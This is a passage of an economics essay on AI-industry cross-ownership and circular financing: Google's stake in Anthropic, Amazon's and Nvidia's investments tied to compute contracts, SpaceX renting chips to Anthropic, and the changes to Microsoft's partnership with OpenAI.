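x(1 − x − y) + a·y(1 − x − y)

The first part is the profit on its own product and the second is its share of the rival's profit. The rival cares only about its own profit, y(1 − x − y). Each firm's best output depends on what the other produces:

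- the investor's best output is x = (1 − (1 + a)y)/2
- the rival's best output is y = (1 − x)/2

Both conditions hold when the investor produces (1 − a)/(3 − a) and the rival produces 1/(3 − a). The price is then also 1/(3 − a).

| Share of the rival (a) | Investor's output | Rival's output | Price increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | None |
| 0.10 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 3.4% |
| 0.14 | 0.301 | 0.350 | 4.9% |
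| 0.30 | 0.259 | 0.370 | 11.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 20.0% |

With a 14% stake in its rival, the investor cuts its own output by almost a tenth. The rival increases its output by half that amount, and customers pay about 5% more.

In this model, an investor would lose money by buying the stake to raise prices. The rival's profit rises from 0.111 to 0.122, while the investor's profit on its own product falls from 0.111 to 0.105. The stake pays the investor another 0.017. Even if the investor paid only 14% of the rival's old profit, or 0.016, for the stake, it would end up with about 0.107, less than the 0.111 it had before. Most of the benefit goes to the rival's other shareholders, so Google would need some other reason to invest.

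The result depends on the rival expanding when the investor holds back. If the firms set prices for products that differ, the rival may respond to the investor's higher price by raising its own, which can benefit the investor. O'Brien and Salop also analysed this case, in which the investor's incentive to raise its price depends on its share of the rival, the fraction of lost sales that go to the rival, and the rival's profit margin.

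That version seems closer to Gemini and Claude, which are different products with published prices. Suppose Google raises Gemini's price and 32% of the lost sales go to Claude, since 32% was roughly Claude's share of the business market in April 2026, according to The Next Web. If Anthropic keeps 40 cents of each dollar as profit, Google's stake earns it about 1.7 cents for each dollar of sales Gemini loses. This affects Google's pricing about as much as a cost increase of 1.7 cents per dollar of sales, which is hardly enough to change its prices.

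### Where the model fits AI badly

The Cournot example has only two firms. Adding a third firm in which neither of them owns shares, such as OpenAI, cuts the price increase from 4.9% to 3.6%, because the third firm also produces more when the investor produces less.

The example also treats the product as fixed, whereas AI developers compete largely by releasing better models. The stake could also affect how much Google spends on improving Gemini. Suppose a research project costs 90 and would bring Gemini 100 of extra profit. If all of that profit comes at Anthropic's expense, Google's stake loses 13.4, so the project brings in only 86.6, less than it costs. If only half comes at Anthropic's expense, the project brings in 93.3 and is still worth doing. A stake of this size would stop only projects that were barely profitable, and a developer that expects a large reward for being first has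 many that are more profitable.

Scarce compute, by contrast, makes the price increase larger. In the example, the rival can produce more whenever it likes, but Anthropic has often lacked the chips to serve its customers. If the rival can't produce more than its original 0.333, the investor cuts its output to 0.310 and the price rises by 7%. But Google may be able to rent Anthropic the chips it doesn't use for Gemini, which would let Anthropic expand as Google cuts back.

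The most important difference is probably that Google's money went to Anthropic itself. In the example, the investor could have bought its shares from an earlier shareholder, which would have given the rival no new resources. Anthropic can spend Google's $33 billion on chips and research, which makes it a stronger competitor. If the new money cut the rival's production costs from 0.05 per unit to zero, the price would be almost exactly what it would have been without the investment, because the rival's lower costs would offset the investor's restraint. A larger improvement would leave customers better off.

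The effect on customers again depends on whether the rival needed the investor's money. If Anthropic would have raised the same sum from venture funds, Google's investment doesn't make it stronger and only softens competition between the two. So a stake in a well-funded rival is worse for customers than a stake in one that would otherwise have run short of money, whereas the investor should prefer roughly the opposite.

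### Is Google holding back?

There is little sign that owning shares in Anthropic has made Google compete less. Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro two days before news of the April investment broke, and co-founder Sergey Brin warned about Claude's lead in coding, according to The Next Web. In October, Google released Gemini 4 Argon and announced a second model, Carbon. Alphabet told investors that month that the Gemini app had a billion users and that businesses and developers were sending its models more than four times as much text and other data as a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK.

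Alphabet's capital spending more than doubled in a year, to $51.4 billion in the third quarter, but this is limited evidence that Google still competes fully with Anthropic despite owning part of it. Some of the new data centres serve Google's cloud customers, including Anthropic, and a company can release models quickly while charging slightly more for them than it otherwise would. A better test would compare how Gemini's prices and release dates changed after each investment with the changes at a developer that owns no part of Anthropic. No one seems to have published such a test, and it might miss an effect of 1% or 2% because there are so few developers and prices change so quickly.

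The stake may also have little influence inside Google. The theory assumes that a company maximises the combined profit from its products and its shares, but Alphabet reports its investment gains separately from operating income, and TheWrap gave third-quarter earnings both with and without the losses on shares. A manager whose bonus depends on Gemini's growth has no reason to compete less hard with Claude. Google also has to match other developers' prices. The Paypers reports that OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models in 2026 and told investors that it might cut them again. A more expensive Gemini would therefore lose customers to a company in which Google has no disclosed stake.

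Alphabet's senior executives approve both the investment in Anthropic and the budget for Gemini. If the stake softens competition, it would more likely do so through their decisions about how to allocate next year's chips than through subscription prices.

### When owning a rival encourages research

Shares in a rival can also give a company a reason to do more research. López and Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, modelled firms that spend money to reduce their production costs when some of what each firm learns helps its competitors. Economists call this benefit a spillover. A firm that owns part of its competitors gets some of the benefit back, whereas a firm with no stake in them ignores it or regards it as a drawback.

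The outcome in their model depends on how much knowledge spills over between firms. If little does, overlapping ownership reduces both research and output. With more spillover, research rises but output still falls. If spillovers are large enough, both rise, and customers can be better off even though the firms have less reason to take sales from one another.

Spillovers in AI can be large. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in 2017, and both OpenAI and Anthropic built on it. Suppose a similar project would cost Google 12 and bring it 10, partly by taking profit of 10 from Anthropic. Google would reject it. But if the published results also help Anthropic earn an extra 30, Anthropic gains 20 overall and Google's stake gains about 2.7, which more than covers the project's loss of 2. If the results help Anthropic earn only an extra 10,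 Anthropic's gain and loss cancel, and the stake makes no difference.

By the same arithmetic, Google has a small reason to share its findings with Anthropic. That reason is weaker than in the paper's model, where all the firms have a stake in one another's profits. Anthropic owns no comparable share of Google, so it has no added incentive to do research that would help Gemini. Frontier developers have become more secretive since 2017, although ideas still spread when researchers change jobs or study a competitor's product. If Google publishes less because Gemini is now a major business, its research helps Anthropic less. Its stake then does less to encourage research, and the loss to that stake from taking Anthropic's customers matters more.

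## Selling compute to a competitor

A stake in a rival gives an investor only slight protection against losing customers to it, so much of the reason to invest is the compute the rival buys. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* pointed out, for example, that the $5 billion Amazon invested in Anthropic in April 2026 can come back to its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), as payment for compute. Amazon keeps its shares, but it doesn't recover the full $5 billion this way because it has to pay to build and run the computers.

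### Following $5 billion around the loop

Circular financing usually works like this:

1. The supplier buys shares in the developer. It has less cash, but it now owns an asset of equal value, so its reported profit doesn't change.
2. The developer commits to buying compute, often over many years and for far more than the supplier invested. The supplier adds the commitment to its backlog, the total of signed orders it hasn't yet delivered.
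3. The supplier delivers the compute and the developer pays. The supplier records revenue, but it also has to pay for chips, buildings, electricity and staff.
4. If other investors later pay a higher price for the developer's shares, the supplier records a gain on the shares it already owns. It receives no cash unless it sells them.

AWS earned $45.6 billion in operating income on $128.7 billion of revenue in 2025, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *AWS CEO Matt Garman sees huge business opportunity for Amazon*. That is a margin of about 35%. If Anthropic spent the whole $5 billion on AWS at that margin, Amazon's accounts would change as follows:

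| Step | Change in Amazon's cash | Change in its operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys shares | −$5bn | None |
| Anthropic pays for compute | +$5bn | +$5bn |
| Amazon pays to provide the compute | −$3.25bn | −$3.25bn |
| Total | −$3.25bn | +$1.75bn |

Amazon ends up with $3.25 billion less cash and owns shares it bought for $5 billion, so the compute sale in effect gave it a 35% discount on the shares. It also reports an operating profit of $1.75 billion, because the share purchase doesn't count as an expense. Circular financing therefore looks better in a supplier's reported profits than in its cash balance.

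Amazon gets the discount only if the capacity would otherwise have gone unsold. If another customer would have paid the same $5 billion, Amazon would have made its $1.75 billion without investing, so it is paying full price for the shares. If the other customer would have paid $6 billion, choosing Anthropic costs Amazon another $1 billion.

Compute was scarce enough in 2026 to affect what suppliers could charge. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments in the third quarter, at significantly higher prices than under multiyear contracts. A cloud provider with spare chips that quarter could have charged the higher price. But suppliers still have good reasons to sign long contracts, because the shortage may end and a ten-year customer makes it easier to plan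 a data centre. Over ten years, Amazon can also build for several customers at once, as long as it can get the chips and the power.

The 35% margin is an average for everything AWS sells, and a customer as large as Anthropic can probably negotiate lower prices. But if a data centre is built and empty, most of its costs have already been paid, and a dollar of sales might leave 80 cents after the remaining costs. A supplier should use this higher figure when trying to fill an empty data centre and the lower one when deciding whether to build.

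### Amazon's two deals

Amazon made similar deals with OpenAI and Anthropic within two months, and GeekWire called them "the same playbook". The terms below come from Amazon's announcements of the two deals, and the valuations come from GeekWire and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI*.

| | OpenAI, February 2026 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial investment | $15bn | $5bn, after $8bn in earlier years |
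| Further money, on conditions | $35bn | Up to $20bn |
| Valuation | $730bn before the round | $380bn |
| New spending on AWS | $100bn over 8 years, added to an existing $38bn contract | More than $100bn over 10 years |
| Capacity on Amazon's own chips | About 2 gigawatts | Up to 5 gigawatts |

At a 35% margin, $100 billion of compute would earn AWS $35 billion. That is less than the $50 billion Amazon promised OpenAI, so even if AWS would have received none of that spending without the investment, Amazon's OpenAI shares must still be worth at least $15 billion for it to break even. The same profit would more than cover the $25 billion it offered Anthropic. Both comparisons overstate Amazon's return, because it invests early and earns the profits over eight or ten years. Both also depend on the developer paying its bills, which it might not do if its shares had lost most of their value.

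Amazon hasn't said publicly what OpenAI must do to receive the other $35 billion of the $50 billion it announced. Tom's Hardware cited a report that OpenAI may have to go public or reach an undefined milestone in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The deadline is the end of 2028, according to *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*, an article on the trade site EcomCrew that relied on GeekWire's reading of official filings. OpenAI does not plan to go public before 2027, so much of the money may still be unpaid.

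Most of the further $20 billion that Amazon announced it would invest in Anthropic, subject to conditions, seems to be loans. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) says Amazon's latest quarterly report describes a credit facility that opens as Amazon reaches milestones for delivering compute, and an option to invest up to $5 billion more. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Fortune's article on Anthropic's prospectus, puts Amazon's potential financing at $15 billion, which would make up the rest. If that is right, Amazon will lend Anthropic money as it delivers the computers that Anthropic has to pay for, which is closer to a car maker offering its customers loans than to a venture investment.

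Anthropic's commitment is firmer. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), it must spend at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036 or pay Amazon the difference. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

Amazon's executives have defended backing both OpenAI and Anthropic. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told CNBC that OpenAI would be one of the "very big winners" and that Amazon still had a strong relationship with Anthropic, Tom's Hardware reported. In April Matt Garman, who runs AWS, said that AWS would be a better partner to OpenAI than Microsoft had been (Heath, 2026, *How Amazon got OpenAI back*). Garman also told Oreskovic that he expects millions of successful AI applications and that Amazon would build only a handful of them. If he is right, AWS earns more by hosting everyone's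 products than by favouring its own.

This explains why AWS wants to sell compute to both developers, but it could do that without Amazon owning shares in them. The investments make more sense if Amazon thought the developers would otherwise buy compute elsewhere. It had reason to worry about that, because OpenAI had bought compute from Microsoft for years and Anthropic was also buying from Google.

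### What Amazon's chips gain

Both contracts commit the developer to using Trainium, Amazon's own AI chips. When Amazon rents out Nvidia's chips, part of what the customer pays goes to Nvidia as profit. With Trainium, Amazon can keep that part or use it to lower its prices. AWS claims that Trainium costs customers 30% to 40% less than equivalent Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

Designing a chip costs Amazon about the same whether it makes ten thousand or ten million, so a few huge customers can determine whether a chip line makes money. Anthropic already uses nearly half a million Trainium2 chips in one cluster, Project Rainier. Anthropic's engineers talk to Amazon's chip designers almost every day, and Amazon says that what they learn from training Claude shapes the next generation of Trainium and benefits other customers.

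Large developers also help Amazon with a software problem. Most AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and moving them to Trainium means rewriting part of the code. Smaller companies may be more willing to switch once OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that Trainium works. OpenAI's endorsement is less independent than it looks, because Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion in the same announcement. Tom's Hardware still called OpenAI's choice a "notably independent validation" because, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI was not financially entangled with Amazon. A large customer that chose Trainium without receiving an investment from Amazon would be a stronger endorsement.

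### Reselling the rival's model

Amazon and Google also earn money when their cloud customers buy Claude. Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through their platforms in 2025, or 47% of its revenue, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Reuters estimates that the platforms collected about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales. In 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's sales went through the three big cloud providers. If they charged the same rate, they earned about $2.3 billion in the first nine months.

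A cloud provider that resells Claude can earn a fee on the sale and also sell Anthropic the compute used to serve the customer. Suppose a company buys $100 of Claude through AWS and Amazon keeps $16. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's cost of serving customers at about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic might spend $15 on AWS, which would earn Amazon another $5. Amazon would earn more if Anthropic also bought compute for research from AWS. Anthropic's total compute bill was 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, and if all of that went to AWS, Amazon's profit on the compute would be about $20.

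Amazon therefore makes between $21 and $36 on the sale, not counting its shares or the cost of running the platform. If the customer had chosen Nova, Amazon's own model, and Nova cost as much to serve as Claude, Amazon would have kept about $85 towards the cost of developing Nova. Amazon would prefer to sell Nova, but the customer chooses the model. Offering Claude pays as long as no more than about a quarter of Claude's buyers would otherwise have bought Nova, or two fifths if Amazon makes $36 on each sale.

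Anthropic gains customers this way, but it depends on its competitors to collect much of its money. Reuters reported that these competitors were responsible for 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025.

The arrangement also makes the two leading developers' revenues hard to compare. Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the $16 fee as a marketing cost, because it sets the price and provides the service. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. The accounting choice doesn't change Anthropic's profit, but it affects valuations based on sales. OpenAI has since begun selling its own models through AWS under a revenue-sharing agreement, Oreskovic reported.

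### How much Anthropic has promised to buy

Reports in the autumn of 2026 gave figures for Anthropic's compute commitments ranging from $54.6 billion to almost $900 billion. The figures come from different versions of its prospectus and measure different things.

| Amount | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $54.6bn | September draft | Contracts that Anthropic couldn't cancel at the end of 2025 |
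| More than $417bn | September draft | Long-term commitments by early 2026 |
| At least $518bn | September draft | Expected spending over a decade |
| $542bn to $567bn | Forlini, from the October filing | The $417bn plus $125bn to $150bn of later capacity |
| About $800bn | Press estimates from the October filing | The separate deals added together, including spending that isn't fixed |
| $895.4bn | November amendment | All purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute |

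The first two figures are far apart because Anthropic signed many of its largest contracts in 2026. Sean dates its hosting contract with Google to March and its contract with Amazon to April. Forlini dated the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but Reuters' date of early 2026 fits better with the much smaller total at the end of 2025.

About 80% of the $518 billion could not be canceled or was payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. That is about $414 billion, so the $518 billion may be roughly the same binding commitments plus about $100 billion of optional spending.

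The public filing in October did not give a total for Anthropic's obligations, as IBTimes UK noted, and journalists calculated their own. Forlini added two numbers that Anthropic had disclosed, while MarketWatch and Tom's Hardware added up individual deals, which MarketWatch put at $807 billion. The $240 billion difference between articles published on the same day therefore comes from how the totals were calculated.

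Some of the rise since September seems to come from new contracts. Anthropic expanded its agreement with SpaceX in October. Around the end of September, it also began signing leases for Anthropic Direct, a plan to have partners build it data centres so that it depends less on its competitors. Forlini put the rent for Anthropic Direct at $125.2 billion over five years. It is unclear how much of this rent the September total already included.

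Anthropic expects to spend an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion on compute beyond its $895.4 billion in commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all own shares in it, a combined minimum of $276.2 billion, or about $34 billion a year by Sean's estimate. The cloud providers can count the money as revenue only after they deliver the capacity, and Anthropic can cancel any part of Microsoft's capacity that arrives too late.

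These minimums also affect what it would cost Anthropic to slow down. At least two thirds of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware. If Anthropic paused a training run because of a safety concern, it would still owe the minimum payments. It could recover some of that money by using the idle chips to serve customers, as long as demand still exceeded its capacity. A developer with fewer customers would be paying for chips it didn't need.

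### Why Nvidia can fund everyone

Nvidia promised to invest $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and up to $10 billion in Anthropic in November 2025. Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic alongside Nvidia, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

If OpenAI loses a customer to Anthropic, Amazon may gain or lose depending on whose compute the customer's requests now use. Nvidia is usually less affected, since both developers use its chips. When developers try to outspend one another, Nvidia can sell more chips to each of them, regardless of who wins. A general slowdown would hurt Nvidia more than a change of leader, so it has a commercial interest in the race continuing.

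Nvidia also earns money when a developer rents computers from another company. Anthropic, for example, uses SpaceX's computers, which run on Nvidia's chips. This makes it harder to tell how many extra chips Nvidia sells because of an investment. If OpenAI would have bought the same number anyway, Nvidia's $30 billion investment brings it shares but no additional sales.

The investment could still pay off if it stops a developer from switching to another company's chips. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, and it has software that moves work between them. Nvidia sells few or no AI chips for each gigawatt that Anthropic runs on Trainium. So Nvidia competes with Anthropic's other investors for Anthropic's orders, though it barely competes with Anthropic itself. Part of Nvidia's gain from the investment may therefore be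 sales taken from other chip makers.

### When renting beats using the chips

SpaceX's position is stranger than Nvidia's because its AI business trains Grok, which competes directly with Claude. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent compute to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October they had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

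Why wouldn't SpaceX use those chips to make Grok better? A company should rent out a block of chips when

rent > value in its own use + qL

L is again the profit lost to a stronger rival, and q is the probability that the rival had no other source of compute. The company pays for the building and most of the electricity in either case, so those costs cancel out.

Suppose a company has ten equal blocks of chips and can rent each to a rival for 3 a year. The first block it uses for its own model is worth 10 a year to it, the second 8, the third 6, the fourth 4 and the fifth 2. The other five are worth 1 each, because the company has too few customers or good experiments to keep them busy. If the rival could easily rent elsewhere, the company should keep four blocks and rent out six. It then makes 46 a year, compared with 35 if it used all ten itself.

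Now suppose the rival can't get chips anywhere else, and each block it rents costs the company 1.5 in lost profit. That leaves only 1.5 of the rent, so the company keeps the fifth block too and rents out five. If the lost profit were 3 per block, it should rent out none. So a company should keep its chips if it has a popular model, plenty of experiments to run and a rival that is short of compute, and rent many of them out if it has more chips than customers.

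SpaceX looks more like the second kind of company. At the full rate, it would receive about $37 billion a year, more than half of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter. Using the same chips for Grok would be better only if they added more value than that each year, including whatever a better model might earn later. SpaceX can also spend the rent on newer chips for Grok, so renting out chips now doesn't necessarily mean falling behind permanently.

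Either side can also end the contract on 90 days' notice, so it is less of a commitment than its size suggests. SpaceX can take the chips back if Grok becomes popular, and Anthropic can leave if it finds cheaper compute. This flexibility is valuable to SpaceX, but it means SpaceX can't treat the $120.5 billion as guaranteed income the way Amazon can with its $110 billion.

A company that expected a huge and lasting reward for winning the AI race, and thought these chips would decide who won, would be unlikely to rent them to a competitor. SpaceX may doubt that the reward is so large, or think Grok is too far behind to win with this equipment. It may also just need the cash. Still, its decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that every developer must use every available chip to beat the others.

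### Do these deals inflate demand?

Critics of circular financing argue that suppliers are paying for their own sales. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) makes a strong version of this case, arguing that an ordinary investor wants a start-up to spend as little as possible on computers, but an investor that also sells the computers profits from the spending. High spending then helps to justify a higher valuation in the next funding round.

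Amazon has an incentive to sell Anthropic more compute than it needs. If Anthropic wastes a dollar on AWS, Amazon makes about 35 cents on the sale and loses 14.6 cents through its share of Anthropic, for a net gain of about 20 cents. Anthropic's other shareholders bear most of the loss. However, Amazon's stake carries no votes, and Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal. Amazon can offer Anthropic financing on attractive terms, but it can't force Anthropic to buy excess compute.

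Where a developer gets its money is one sign of whether its demand is real. In the third quarter, Anthropic's customers paid it $16.96 billion and its compute bill was $9.86 billion, so it didn't need its suppliers' money to pay for the compute it was using, although it had other costs too. The criticism fits OpenAI better, because it spent about two dollars for each one it earned. OpenAI would have to cut its orders if its investors, some of which are also its suppliers, stopped funding it.

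Like Fortune's critic, Grogan also objects that Amazon could influence its own reported gains. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and valued its stake at $60.6 billion by February 2026. The same reply applies, because outside investors, the Singaporean fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue, led that month's funding round, according to AllMind. At the listing price in November, Amazon's stake was worth more than $100 billion.

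Grogan concluded in March that the financing structure was already collapsing. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has more than tripled since then. That growth is strong evidence against Grogan's conclusion, but it doesn't show that Anthropic can pay for everything it has ordered. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the compute. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

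### What happens if revenue disappoints

Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to pay for much of its compute whether or not it has customers, while its customers can leave. Reuters reported that two customers each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025, and that many of its biggest customers have no long-term contract. A minimum payment therefore protects Amazon only while Anthropic can afford to pay it.

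Anthropic is unlikely to run out of money soon. At the end of September it had about $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, more than twice the $69.8 billion due over the next twelve months. The public offering and the private share sale then together raised more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal. The greater danger comes later in the contracts, if Anthropic's revenue stops growing before the suppliers have delivered all the capacity.

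Responding to fears of overbuilding, Garman told Platformer that Amazon can resell land and power it doesn't need (*The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*). He said it orders servers only a few months ahead, when it has a better idea of demand, and that customers often commit to using them for three or five years.

This answer is good for land but weaker for chips, which lose value quickly as better ones appear. The customers' commitments are also less reassuring because so many come from two companies. Anthropic's minimum commitment alone equals about 19% of the $578 billion AWS backlog at the end of September, according to Sean. If most of OpenAI's $138 billion was still outstanding, the two developers made up roughly two fifths of the backlog.

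How much Amazon would lose depends on why a developer failed. If Anthropic lost its customers to OpenAI, Amazon's shares in Anthropic would fall, but OpenAI would need more compute and might take over the data centres Anthropic no longer needed. Owning shares in both developers would also limit Amazon's loss. If businesses instead decided that AI wasn't worth what they were paying, both developers would struggle. Amazon could then lose money on its shares, its loans and its compute contracts, while trying to rent out spare chips when every other cloud provider was doing the same.

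## What investors get besides shares: control, exclusivity and information

Shares and compute sales are the easiest parts of these deals to price. The contracts can also give an investor a say in the developer's decisions, early access to its models and information about its technology and finances. The earlier worked example assigned these rights no value, and investing was worthwhile only if the chance that the money was decisive was below 0.4. Rights worth $6 billion would raise that limit to 0.6.

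Most of the contracts are secret. The best public description comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies that enforce US competition law. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Because they had to protect trade secrets, they often wrote that "at least one" partnership includes a right without naming the partnership. The information the companies provided also ends in September 2024, before most of the money in these deals changed hands.

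### The rights in the contracts

In at least one partnership, the cloud provider's executives can advise the developer, and in at least one the provider gets advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. An investor with its own model can respond to early notice of a partner's new model by changing a price or bringing forward a release, but such notice is of little use to an investor that only wants a return.

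**Exclusivity and parity.** An exclusive contract stops the developer from using other clouds or selling through them. Parity terms are milder, requiring the developer to treat the cloud provider's customers as well as its own. One contract in effect barred the developer from releasing a new model directly before it was available on the provider's cloud, or from keeping a better version for direct customers. One provider sought parity in release dates, features, prices, marketing and even the pay of the developer's salespeople.

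Parity protects the provider's income from reselling. Without it, a developer could keep its newest model for direct customers and avoid the reseller's fee. Exclusivity is worth more because it can bring in customers who would otherwise have chosen another cloud. It helps most when the provider's own model is weak, since those customers weren't going to buy that model anyway.

**Revenue shares.** More than one partnership gives the provider a share of the developer's revenue. According to press reports cited by FTC staff, this can include revenue from sales the developer makes directly. Unlike a claim on profits, a revenue share pays the provider even while the developer is losing money.

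**Required spending.** FTC staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, although one provider had said publicly that a separate team decided on its investment. One company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another thought that building capacity for its partner carried little risk, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the partner ran out of money. Providers that train their own models have more use for that capacity.

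Access to technical and business information is probably the right that matters most to a competitor. One provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were good enough. At another, executives agreed that it made no sense to pay for both a partner's models and their own. At least one provider could use the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on that output. Some contracts let engineers work inside the other company, and one respondent called these engineers the "primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One provider also received weekly revenue trends and customer updates.

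Suppose a company plans to spend $10 billion on experiments next year, including $4 billion on ideas its partner has already tried and abandoned. Knowing which ideas to skip could save it the $4 billion. A 14% stake in the partner would return that much only if the partner earned about $29 billion in profit. An investor without a laboratory would save nothing, so a contract that provides this information is worth more to a competitor than to a pension fund.

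That advantage harms the developer. One company's documents mentioned the risk of a provider "cloning" its partner's research. The 2007 study of financial contracts found that competitors pay more for start-ups' shares, and this risk may help explain why.

Some of the information is useful even to a provider with no interest in copying models. One provider, quoted in the FTC staff's summary, described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Knowing early what a leading developer will need can prevent expensive mistakes in planning data centres.

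### How Microsoft's rights over OpenAI changed

The 2019 deal made Microsoft OpenAI's only cloud provider and required OpenAI to move its software to Azure. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still doing so 17 months later. Microsoft also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology had an unusual exclusion for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's own nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, so Microsoft could lose access to new technology just as it became most valuable.

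In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft had no vote on the decision. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Microsoft's job offer was credible because it had computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, and these gave it more influence that week than its share of future profits did.

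Microsoft then put more effort into its own models. In March 2024 it made a deal with the start-up Inflection and hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, to run Microsoft AI. In August 2025 that division released MAI-1-preview, which Microsoft called its first foundation model trained entirely in-house. Meanwhile, OpenAI was looking for more compute. Its leaders thought Microsoft was supplying servers too slowly, according to press reports that FTC staff cited.

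In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its role as OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the chance to provide new capacity before buying elsewhere. Such a right can still discourage other suppliers, because preparing a bid is expensive and Microsoft could take the business by matching it.

OpenAI restructured as a more conventional for-profit company that October. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, then worth roughly $135 billion. It gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing orders, whose size was unknown, and in exchange OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. An independent panel would now have to confirm any announcement of AGI. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with other companies, which the earlier contract had restricted.

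The remaining exclusivity lasted six months. Amazon's February 2026 deal with OpenAI included plans to offer OpenAI's product for building AI agents through AWS, and Microsoft considered suing for breach of contract, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). In April, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract instead.

| Microsoft's right | Original deal | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
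|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying compute | Exclusive | Not exclusive; $250bn order | Azure is still the main cloud |
| Offering OpenAI's models to cloud customers | No other cloud | Mostly no other cloud | Any cloud, but Azure first |
| Licence to models and products | Excludes AGI | To 2032, including after AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Yes | Until a panel confirms AGI | To 2030, with a cap |
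| Pursuing AGI itself | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed |

News reports differ on some of the April terms. The Irish Times described the non-exclusive licence as applying after 2032, but Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights* says it runs through 2032, which fits the October agreement better. The Irish Times also wrote that the old AGI clause could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have kept its licence to models and products after AGI but lost its exclusivity, as WAM's *Microsoft, OpenAI rewrite partnership* (2026) reported, and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

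"We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the reporters. Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's product revenue, including sales through rival clouds, according to The Irish Times. At OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, that is about $2 billion a quarter, or $32 billion from 2027 through 2030. If there had been a 10% chance each year that AGI would end the payments, Microsoft could have expected only about $25 billion. The certainty gained by removing that clause would then be worth roughly $7 billion, or less if the cap applies. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's technology on its own servers.

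The revenue share makes up for much more of the profit Microsoft loses when customers switch to OpenAI than Google's stake in Anthropic does for Google. If the $100 million contract in the earlier example moved from Microsoft's own AI products to ChatGPT, the revenue share would return $20 million of the $40 million in lost profit, compared with at most $5.4 million from Google's stake.

Revenue sharing can also soften competition on both sides, because Microsoft loses less when OpenAI wins a sale and OpenAI keeps only 80 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. Once OpenAI has paid the maximum under the cap, Microsoft receives nothing from further sales and regains its full incentive to compete. The companies haven't published the size of the cap, though one person familiar with the deal expected an annual limit.

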